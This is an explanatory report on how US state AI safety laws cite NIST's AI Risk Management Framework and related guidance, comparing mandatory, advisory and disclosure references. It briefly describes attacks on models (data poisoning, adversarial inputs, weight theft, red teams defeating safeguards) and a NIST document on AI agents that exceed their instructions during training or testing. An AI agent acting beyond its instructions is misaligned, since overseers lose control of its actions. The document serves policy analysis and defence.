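# How AI safety laws use voluntary standards from NIST and government AI security institutes

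## Voluntary standards, binding law and the bodies involved

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on technical documents written outside the legislature. A statute may require the developer of a powerful AI model to manage the risk of a catastrophe but leave the method to a framework from a government laboratory, an international management standard, or the industry's "best practices". These documents are not binding in themselves, but a statute, a contract or a court can give them varying degrees of legal weight. In Texas, a company that complies with a recognised AI risk framework can use this as a defence against the state's claims. California only requires its largest developers to publish how they approach such standards. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found references to such documents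 in the AI laws of five states: Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana.

### Who writes what

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Congress or the California State Legislature, and it binds everyone it covers. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes using power given to it by a statute, and it binds in the same way. Guidance is advice from a public body. An agency doesn't need the power to make rules to publish guidance, and a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

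The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets federal policy on standards in Circular A-119. The circular defines a standard broadly, as rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, in common and repeated use, together with "related management systems practices" (OMB, 2016). This definition covers both the dimensions of a bolt and a company's routine for reviewing its risks, but not professional standards of personal conduct or institutional codes of ethics. Most of the documents that AI laws cite by name are management standards, which describe how an organisation should run itself and seldom set a number that a model has to reach.

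A voluntary standard and a binding rule can have the same content, and differ only in whether compliance is mandatory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which OMB cites, defines a "technical regulation" as a document on product characteristics or production methods "with which compliance is mandatory". A voluntary standard therefore becomes, in effect, a regulation once a statute orders companies to comply with it.

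OMB also sorts standards by who writes them. A voluntary consensus standard comes from a body that opens its process to interested parties, keeps any single interest from dominating, hears appeals and decides by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. A government-unique standard is one that the federal government writes for its own regulations and purchasing. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits neither category neatly, because a federal agency wrote it for private organisations to use. It originated as guidance, but lawmakers treat it as a voluntary standard. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, listed it in the same clause as ISO 42001, which comes from a private international body.

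### NIST, the private bodies and the institutes

NIST opened in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a profile by IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It is a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce, and the technologies that rely on its work include the electric grid, atomic clocks and computer chips. NIST's *General Information* describes it as a "non-regulatory federal agency". It cannot fine an AI developer, order a company to test a model or stop a release.

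*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI oversight with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets binding national safety standards. NIST can measure AI systems and make recommendations, but it has no power to set binding standards.

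In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF but did not require anyone to follow it. NIST spent 18 months on the framework and published the first version in January 2023. "The framework is intended for voluntary use," Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said in MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. A May 2026 entry in an OECD policy database, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), still describes it as non-binding. The chairman of the House science committee, Brian Babin, has supported this approach, praising the "long history of developing non-regulatory standards" at NIST and its parent department in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*.

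NIST is non-regulatory but still subject to politics. Its fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists congressional mandates and presidential orders first among the drivers of its AI work, ahead of the needs of industry and researchers.

Outside government, the most important bodies here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, draft the standards, and the members vote on them. The joint ISO/IEC 42001 standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews by which an organisation controls how it builds or uses AI. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it meets these requirements. It must meet them to claim conformity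 with the standard, but they are not legal obligations unless a legislature makes them so.

AI security institutes are a newer kind of public body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. Most have no power to give orders. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American institute is part of NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American institute's tasks include writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and evaluating models, and it works with developers through voluntary agreements.

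The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported the change and the institute's new priorities. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that it covers official documents and communications across the federal government. CAISI has since become CAISSI. "SI" in a recent federal document means what "AI" meant in an older one, though the AI RMF keeps its old name even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

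For example, on 24 November 2026 the center invited public comment on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, and it matters most when the task is dangerous, such as making a weapon. The final version would not bind developers by itself, but it could acquire legal force later if a statute tied a duty to "best practices" and a court treated the document as evidence of what those are.

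### Frontier models and large frontier developers

Many of the laws that cite standards in this loose way apply only to the most powerful models and the companies behind them. The working definitions come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "foundation model" as a model with broad training data and general outputs that people can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting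 the work into stages.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A start-up with a huge computing budget but few sales would not have to publish one. Other laws set their own thresholds.

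### Why lawmakers borrow standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that departs from the rule must report its reasons to OMB. OMB justifies the policy partly because it saves the government the expense of writing its own standards, and partly because it gives agencies access to private expertise. Neither the Act nor the Circular binds Congress or the state legislatures when they write statutes. Legislators use voluntary standards by choice, but the argument from expertise applies more strongly to them. Developers, laboratories and NIST employ people who could design a test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but few legislative offices do.

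Speed is another reason, though it applies more clearly to revising a standard than to writing the first version. AI "changes faster than legislation can keep pace", as Fryc puts it, and the legislatures of Texas and Montana meet in regular session only every second year, whereas NIST can revise a document whenever it is ready. It is doubtful that NIST produces first versions faster than legislatures do. The AI RMF took 18 months, while SB 53 went from introduction on 7 January 2025 to enactment on 29 September, less than nine months, although the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before and a working group had already done preparatory work.

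Lawmakers also want consistency. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, and if all fifty wrote their own risk procedures, it would have to duplicate a lot of work. OMB tells agencies to consider whether state and local governments already use a standard for the same purpose, since using it too would "increase consistency across jurisdictions". States that cite the same document make more similar demands, but the consequences of following or ignoring it can still differ widely. Fryc found that the same frameworks carry different legal weight from state to state.

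The main worry about borrowing a voluntary standard is that its text may be too vague to enforce. OMB warns agencies that a standard's wording "may contain too much detail as well as too little", and tells them to check whether they could enforce compliance with it. AI standards are more likely to contain too little. To prove a breach, an official has to show either that the product failed to achieve a required result (under what OMB calls a "performance standard") or that the company failed to use a required method (under a "prescriptive" one). A recommendation for regular risk reviews specifies neither. A company that held one short meeting a year could argue that it had complied, and a court might well agree.

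Legislators who write a technical rule themselves can make it as precise as they like, but it becomes outdated as technology changes. The threshold of 10^26 operations is about as clear as a legal test can be, but it will stay the same even if better training methods let a developer reach the same dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computing power. California's legislators anticipated this problem. Their law, in AGORA's text, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking account of new technology and "widely accepted national and international standards". The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to make. Borrowed standards also become outdated, and many commenters on OMB's Circular favoured reviewing federal rules that cite them every three to five years. That interval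 may suit slower-changing technologies such as pressure vessels, but it would span several generations of AI models.

### What the verb does

How far a voluntary document binds depends largely on one verb in the law that cites it. Imagine that a respected body publishes a document recommending that outsiders test every frontier model before release. A legislature could refer to it in any of these ways:

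- A developer **shall comply with** the document.
- A developer **shall consider** the document.
- A developer **shall describe how it incorporates** the document.

Suppose a company reads the recommendation, decides that outside testing would be slow and might leak trade secrets, and has its own staff do the tests. Under "shall comply with", the company has broken the law, and the state only has to prove that no outsider tested the model. Under "shall consider", it has probably obeyed the law, provided its records show that someone weighed the recommendation. The state would have to prove that nobody seriously considered it, which is hard if the company keeps minutes. Under "shall describe how it incorporates", the company obeys the law by truthfully disclosing that it uses no outside testers. It breaks the law if it publishes nothing or claims a test that never took place.

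The phrase "shall comply with" creates a mandatory reference to a standard, "shall consider" creates an advisory reference, and "shall describe" creates a disclosure duty. Laws and bills use all three types, in slightly different words. Fryc cites a New York bill, S 1169, that would require a risk management policy that conforms with the AI RMF or another standard that the state attorney general chooses. Colorado's original Act required organisations that use AI systems to have a policy that "aligns" with such a framework, but a state working group dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revision. Montana's law, which covers AI in critical infrastructure, requires a framework that considers outside standards.

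California deliberately chose to require disclosure, so a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The word "approaches" loosens the duty further, since a developer could apparently write that it has looked at the national standards and adopted none of them. Analysts for the California Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed.

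The same section of SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, but not with any outside standard. The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require the developer to hire any. If the developer promises third-party tests in its framework and then skips them, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

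## What NIST's AI documents ask of a developer

A large frontier developer in California has to describe how it approaches "national standards", and the obvious one to start with is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is a little over 40 pages long and has two parts. In the first, NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system works accurately and consistently, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. Its makers are open about it and accountable for it, and people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. The second part, called the Core, describes what an organisation should have in place to achieve these characteristics.

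### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The Core divides risk management into four functions, which NIST splits into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a few sentences at most.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
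| Map | 5 | 18 | The system's purpose, setting and possible harms | The organisation estimates how likely and how large each impact is |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests and monitoring of the risks found under Map | The organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Responses to those risks | Someone decides whether development or deployment should proceed |

Suppose a developer is training a model that knows a lot of chemistry. Under Map, the developer would identify the model's likely users and note that someone might try to make a nerve agent with it. Under Measure, the developer would test how much the model helps with that. Under Manage, the developer would decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. Govern covers the organizational arrangements for the other three functions, such as who has the authority to hold back a release. NIST expects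 most users of the framework to set up Govern first and then begin with Map, but they can take the functions in any order and should keep revisiting them.

An organisation that adopts NIST's voluntary framework may apply all the categories and subcategories or only some. The actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist". The Playbook, an online companion, suggests practical steps, which are also voluntary.

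The most important gap for safety law is that NIST doesn't prescribe a level of risk tolerance, its term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Where no existing rule or guideline sets a level, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. The framework does firmly recommend that when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. But the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic and what counts as managing it sufficiently.

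### MEASURE 2.7 in practice

In the one-sentence subcategory MEASURE 2.7, NIST states that a system's security and resilience, "as identified in the MAP function", "are evaluated and documented". Elsewhere in the framework, NIST describes a secure system as one with protections that keep out unauthorised access and use, and a resilient system as one that withstands unexpected events and fails gracefully if it has to fail. The common concerns NIST lists include adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model go wrong), data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and the theft of models or data.

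A frontier developer that took this seriously might go through four steps:

1. **List the threats.** Attackers could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who holds them run the model. They could also corrupt its training data or find wording that gets round its safeguards. A draft taxonomy of such attacks from NIST (2026) offers a shared vocabulary, including for attacks on agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves.
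2. **Choose the tests.** Under MEASURE 1.1, the developer starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it leaves unmeasured.
3. **Run them.** The developer could hire specialists to try to break into the computers that hold the weights. A second group, a "red team" that plays the part of the attacker, could try to defeat the model's safeguards. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or the company's own experts, provided that these experts were not front-line developers of the system.
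4. **Record the results** and give them to whoever makes the decisions under Manage.

NIST's framework doesn't specify how demanding a security evaluation must be. It names no test and sets no threshold or pass mark. One developer might pay ten specialists to attack its systems for three months, while another asks two engineers from a different department to spend an afternoon on it. Both could document that they had evaluated their security.

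MEASURE 2.7 doesn't require a good result. If a red team steals the weights and the developer documents the theft, the developer has literally achieved the outcome. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is stricter because the developer has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk doesn't exceed the risk tolerance it set for itself. The Manage function then calls for a response to high-priority risks, but NIST's list of possible responses includes accepting them.

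### Guidance closer to frontier models

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every kind and size, and adapts it to particular settings or technologies through "profiles". The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, came out on 26 July 2024 and extends the framework to large language models, as the security company NordLayer explains in its guide to the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer would use the profile and the framework together.

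Frontier laws mostly address catastrophic harm, and the NIST document closest to that subject is AI 800-1, which covers deliberate misuse of a model to harm public safety or national security. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has seven objectives. A developer should identify how people could misuse its model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose how it has done this. The draft suggests practices for meeting the objectives, with recommendations for carrying them out and examples of records a developer could keep.

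The first objective is much more specific than the AI RMF. Before training starts, the developer draws up "threat profiles". Each one identifies a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm and compares them with what the attacker could do using existing tools, because the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk the model adds. A model adds little risk by repeating a recipe from a widely available textbook, but it may add a lot if it can explain why an attempt failed.

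AI 800-1 also supplies much of the detail that MEASURE 2.7 leaves out. It suggests break-in tests, limits on which employees can reach the weights, and controls that require two people to act together. Before relying on a red team's results, a developer should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the team is weaker, the developer can compensate, for example by giving it extra access to the model. The records would cover who was on the team, how long they had and how far they got, so a reader could tell if the test had been short or understaffed.

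The draft recommends that a developer who depends on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse should build it only once the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated", and should adjust or halt the work if that risk grows. It gives no figure for "sufficiently". Developers may also use other practices, and the institute suggests that they record why these "match or exceed the efficacy" of its own. This resembles a "comply or explain" rule, but both complying and explaining are voluntary.

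AI 800-2 is narrower and covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. The draft guides technical staff through choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of agents, which may complete a task once and fail at the next attempt.

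A statistical companion, AI 800-3, covers how far to trust a score. Using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, NIST showed that generalised linear mixed models often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods do. This helps anyone deciding whether a model that scores 81% is really better than one that scores 79%. Neither AI 800-3 nor AI 800-2 specifies what score is good enough.

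NIST is developing two kinds of security guidance for AI. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the profile's three concerns as protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI. The control overlays are more detailed. Each overlay selects specific safeguards, called controls, from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one type of system. Overlays could help auditors, since it is easier to check whether a company has a particular safeguard than whether it has "evaluated" its security. But the outline that NIST circulated in January 2026, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, covers organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, not the training of frontier models.

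NIST's most concrete advice for frontier developers is in one of its newest documents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which it wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. The document contains ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. It recommends that developers, where possible, let agents connect only to approved network addresses, build a way to shut them down quickly, and notify the government after an incident.

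### Which documents are final

A developer that says it follows "NIST guidance" may be following a draft that NIST later rewrites or drops. The table gives each document's latest known stage as of late 2026.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (AI 100-1) | General AI risk management | Final, January 2023; revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | The AI RMF applied to generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
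| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark scores | Published |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft; comments closed January 2026 |
| Control overlays for SP 800-53 | Specific safeguards for AI systems | Concept paper, August 2025; one outline, January 2026 |
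| Critical infrastructure profile | The AI RMF applied to energy, health care, transport and similar services | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Key practices for incidents | Agents that act outside their instructions | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102e2026 | Types of attack on AI systems | Initial public draft, November 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, November 2026 |

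NIST has not yet published an AI RMF 2.0, so version 1.0, from January 2023, remains current. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework says that version 1.0 "is being updated", partly because the White House wants certain topics removed. NIST planned from the start to review the framework with formal outside input by 2028 at the latest.

AI 800-1 has been stalled for longer. Its second draft replaced one from summer 2024, and the comment period closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists its status since then as "processing consultation". The November 2026 draft on uplift covers some of the same topics under one of NIST's new SP 2400 numbers. It is unclear whether NIST intends that draft to replace AI 800-1 or to exist alongside it.

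The Cyber AI Profile was further along. In spring 2026 AlgeriaTech reported that it had more than 6,500 contributors and that NIST was moving from a preliminary draft to an initial public draft. So of the documents that deal specifically with the most powerful models, only the incident practices are finished, and they cover a single problem.

### Process standards and performance standards

Nearly everything in these documents is a process standard, which describes what an organisation should do. A performance standard instead sets a result for the product. For cars, a process standard would have the manufacturer carry out crash tests and keep the records, while a performance standard would limit how hard the dummy's head hits the dashboard.

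A performance version of MEASURE 2.7 might require that a model give useful help in no more than one in 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon. An official could prove a breach by testing the model, but the testing would be a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. This assumes that the attempts are independent and are a fair sample of what attackers would try, but real attackers reuse and share tricks that work.

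NIST gave similar reasons for caution in the AI RMF, citing a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" and warning that people can oversimplify or game measurements. Two years later, the AI Safety Institute added in AI 800-1 that a model's results on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another, even when the tasks look alike. These are good reasons not to invent a passing score, but weaker reasons not to specify a minimum test, such as how much time and access a red team should get, because NIST could do that without knowing what score is safe.

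NIST does measure performance in other work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Developers can't easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen, so a legislature or an agency could base a performance standard on such grades by setting a minimum.

Like the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, but it sets requirements, and an auditor can withhold the certificate from a company that fails one. The AI RMF has outcomes that users choose from, so an auditor has no agreed list to check. An online glossary describes the framework as "Not certifiable".

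The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap heavily. Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a page by a seller of compliance software, links the AI RMF to 80 controls, 78 of which also serve at least one other framework in the company's library, which includes ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore probably done much of what the AI RMF recommends. But the certificate is evidence of how the company manages AI. It doesn't show that any particular model passed a safety test, and two certified companies could accept very different levels of danger.

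### Whether anyone can "comply" with the AI RMF

Strictly speaking, nobody can comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), because it has no fixed set of requirements. A company that has adopted a dozen of its 72 subcategories can truthfully claim to use the framework. Companies that want a checklist have to write their own, and their lists may differ. The vendor Modulos divides the AI RMF into 105 requirements, and another vendor could reasonably come up with 60.

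NIST offers a partial substitute. An organisation can describe the outcomes it achieves now in a "Current Profile" and the outcomes it wants in a "Target Profile", then work on closing the gap. If it published both, outsiders could check its progress, but only against a target it had set for itself, much as California holds developers to their own frontier AI frameworks.

Supporters of this flexibility point to the range of users. A clinic that buys scheduling software and a company that trains a frontier model face different dangers, so a single pass mark would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Inside Privacy makes this case for the Cyber AI Profile, whose outcomes suit both organisations with mature security programmes and those just starting. Flexible wording also stays useful as technology changes: NIST finished the AI RMF in January 2023, and a developer can apply its Map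 and Measure functions to today's AI agents without waiting for a new edition.

Critics reply that authorities can't enforce a standard that nobody can fail. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says AI has "No common measuring stick" like the one for nuclear facilities, which have required safeguards for each hazard category. Without one, it argues, "regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them". In a comment on AI 800-2, The Box Commons (2026) asked NIST to address evaluations done for certification, since regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results. NIST's framework also contains little evidence that using it makes AI safer. In 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to "future NIST activities".

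The critics have the better argument where the law is concerned. The AI RMF's flexibility does little harm when a company adopts it to manage risks well, but it does more when a company wants a legal benefit for as little work as possible, because an outsider can then catch only crude failures, such as missing records or a test that never took place. Regulators and courts may still rely on NIST's documents. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. MEASURE 2.7 would give a judge almost no help in deciding whether an evaluation by two engineers in one afternoon was enough.

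## Mandatory and advisory references in the text of a law

MEASURE 2.7 is the sentence in NIST's framework on evaluating and documenting a system's security. A law can cite it in several ways, from making it part of the law's own text to only recommending it.

The differences are clearest when a developer has a good reason for not following the document. For example, a company might hire specialists to spend two months trying to steal its model's weights. They find several weaknesses, and the company starts to repair them. But it keeps no written results, because a thief could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses to break in. The company has evaluated its security without documenting the results, so it has done half of what MEASURE 2.7 describes.

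| Form of reference | What the developer must do | What an enforcer must prove | If the developer departs for a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Obey the document as part of the rule | The developer didn't do what the document requires | Breach, unless the rule allows exceptions |
| Duty to implement | Put the document into practice | The law covers this document, and the developer didn't put it into practice | Breach, unless the document allows alternatives |
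| Duty to consider | Weigh the document before deciding | Nobody gave it real thought | No breach |
| Duty to disclose | Publish how, or whether, it uses the document | The statement is missing or false | No breach, if the statement is truthful |
| Recommendation | Nothing | Nothing, as there is no duty to enforce | No breach |

### Incorporation by reference

Federal agencies have a formal procedure for turning an outside document into law. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a), part of the Freedom of Information Act, agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An agency generally can't enforce an unpublished requirement against anyone who didn't actually know about it. The same provision lets agencies refer to long technical documents instead of reprinting them. An outside document counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects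 and the Director of the Federal Register approves its incorporation by reference.

Under 1 CFR Part 51, an agency proposing a rule that incorporates a document by reference must summarise the document and explain how people can get it. The final rule must identify the document by title, date, edition and publisher, and must make clear that the document is a requirement. Approval covers that edition only, so the publisher can't change the rule by revising the document.

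A standard can be "reasonably available" without being free. Anyone can download the AI RMF for free, but ISO charges for copies of ISO/IEC 42001. Circular A-119 directs agencies to consider the price and whether the publisher will let people read the document online for free.

An agency can use this procedure to incorporate a security standard for AI models only if Congress has already authorised it to regulate the subject, and NIST has no such authority. Part 51 doesn't apply to Congress or state legislatures, which can cite any document they choose in a statute.

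The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act's preference for voluntary consensus standards also affects which document an agency chooses. An agency writing a rule on managing AI risk would have to consider ISO/IEC 42001 or another consensus standard first, and would probably have to justify choosing NIST's framework instead.

If an agency with the necessary power incorporated MEASURE 2.7, the company with no written results would be in breach, and the agency could prove it by asking for the record. The company's reason might persuade officials to be lenient, but it wouldn't be a defence unless the rule allowed exceptions. Federal workplace safety law allows exceptions through "variances", which an employer can get by showing that its own method protects workers as well as the required one.

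Because MEASURE 2.7 refers to the Map function, a rule that incorporated only this sentence would also leave open which threats the developer has to evaluate. The agency would have to incorporate parts of Map as well or write its own list of threats. Even then, an evaluation by two engineers in one afternoon would arguably comply, because incorporating a vague sentence makes it binding but no more demanding.

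### Duties to implement, consider and disclose

A law can impose a duty to implement, which requires the developer to put a document into practice without making the document part of the law. If the law names a single document and edition, the effect is much the same as incorporation. But the duty can also cover a class of documents, such as all relevant guidance from NIST. The enforcer then has to prove that a particular document belongs to the class and that the developer did not implement it.

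NIST lets users of the AI RMF choose among its 72 subcategories, so a company required to "implement" the framework could claim to have done so by adopting 71 of them and leaving out MEASURE 2.7. The state would reply that the legislature can't have meant to create a duty that companies could meet by choosing whichever subcategories suited them. It's hard to predict who would win. The legislature could avoid the dispute by listing the subcategories it wants to make compulsory.

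Under a duty to consider, the company in the example probably complies if its head of security explains to the managers why a written list of weaknesses would be dangerous, and they agree. An enforcer who thinks they chose badly has no case, because the duty requires them to deliberate but leaves the decision to them.

Under a duty to disclose, the company could state publicly that it tests its security but keeps no written results. Customers, insurers and journalists could then press it to explain, and that pressure is the main reason for imposing such a duty. If the company instead publicly claimed to follow MEASURE 2.7 in full, an enforcer could use the missing records to prove the claim false.

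A recommendation has no direct legal effect. In 2018 the California Legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 principles for developing AI responsibly, as guiding values for AI policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the principles as "Aspirational rather than prescriptive". Disregarding them is not itself illegal, although a court might treat a widely endorsed recommendation as evidence of what careful developers do.

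### Safe harbours and presumptions

A legislature can also reward developers for following a document without requiring them to. These rewards don't fit on the same scale, because a developer that ignores the document loses a benefit but doesn't violate a duty.

If the benefit is an affirmative defence, the developer has to prove that it followed the document. The company in the example would have to rely on the specialists' memories of what they tested, and it would probably fail to prove that the testing was "documented". That alone wouldn't lose it the case, since the state would still have to prove the violation it alleged. A rebuttable presumption helps the developer more. Once the developer proves that it followed the document, the court has to assume that it met the legal duty unless the state shows otherwise.

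Presumptions work best when the condition is easy to check. California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to tell employees about their rights as whistleblowers. The bill would have presumed that developers had done so if they displayed a notice in every workplace or sent every employee a written notice each year. An inspector can see whether a notice is on the wall. If a presumption depended on NIST's MEASURE 2.7, the parties would have to argue about what counts as an evaluation, and an afternoon's work by two engineers might be enough to qualify.

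### SB 1047 as introduced

Within a few months, SB 1047 changed from requiring developers to implement guidance to requiring them to consider it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between then and early September.

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), created a category called "covered guidance", which included:

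- applicable guidance from NIST and from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division;
- industry best practices, including the precautions and tests of developers with comparable models, and any safety standards that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognised;
- applicable "safety-enhancing standards" from standards organisations.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. For example, the model might help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In making this determination, the developer had to "incorporate all covered guidance". If it couldn't rule out a hazardous capability, it had to implement "all covered guidance" before training began. Analysts for the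 Senate Judiciary Committee expected most developers to be unable to rule one out at that stage, so the duty to implement the guidance would have applied to most new frontier models.

This mandatory reference was exceptionally broad. In a summary on JD Supra, a law firm also read the bill as requiring developers to implement "all guidance issued by NIST and industry best practices". These companies would have had to follow the AI RMF to the extent that it was "applicable". For a first violation, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or up to $20 million for a model with $200 million in such costs. The bill did not make this penalty conditional on any harm.

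The part about industry practice would have been the hardest to obey. If one developer hired outsiders to attack its systems for two months, and another had its own staff test its systems with full access to the code, a third might have had to do both. The third developer might not have known about these tests, since companies keep many of their security practices secret. The Frontier Model Division's guidance would have had nearly the force of regulation, because the division could have issued "more specific requirements" that developers would have had to implement.

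The first version also gave legal weight to risks that others had identified. A developer couldn't rely on a safety determination that overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if a comparable developer, the US AI Safety Institute or the Frontier Model Division had identified it by the time of release. The institute couldn't give developers orders, but a developer could not have claimed that a risk the institute had identified by then was unforeseeable.

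### From "implement" to "consider"

Opponents objected to the bill's definition of "covered guidance" at the first committee hearing, in April. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said it was unclear what would count as an industry best practice or a standards organisation. The coalition wanted the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work before the state considered safety protocols tied to the institute's standards. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because nobody could yet list all the right guidelines or the organisations that would write them.

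Both sides had a point, but the coalition's argument was stronger when applied to a duty to implement standards. A legislature can reasonably leave room for future standards, but it is harder to justify penalties of millions of dollars for failing to follow documents that the law doesn't identify. The committee's analysts found the language "arguably overly vague" and noted that prosecutors also needed concrete standards to hold developers to.

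The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, defined covered guidance more narrowly. The definition included only guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, and industry best practices, that were relevant to managing the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. It no longer mentioned standards organisations or academic experts, but developers still had to implement all covered guidance.

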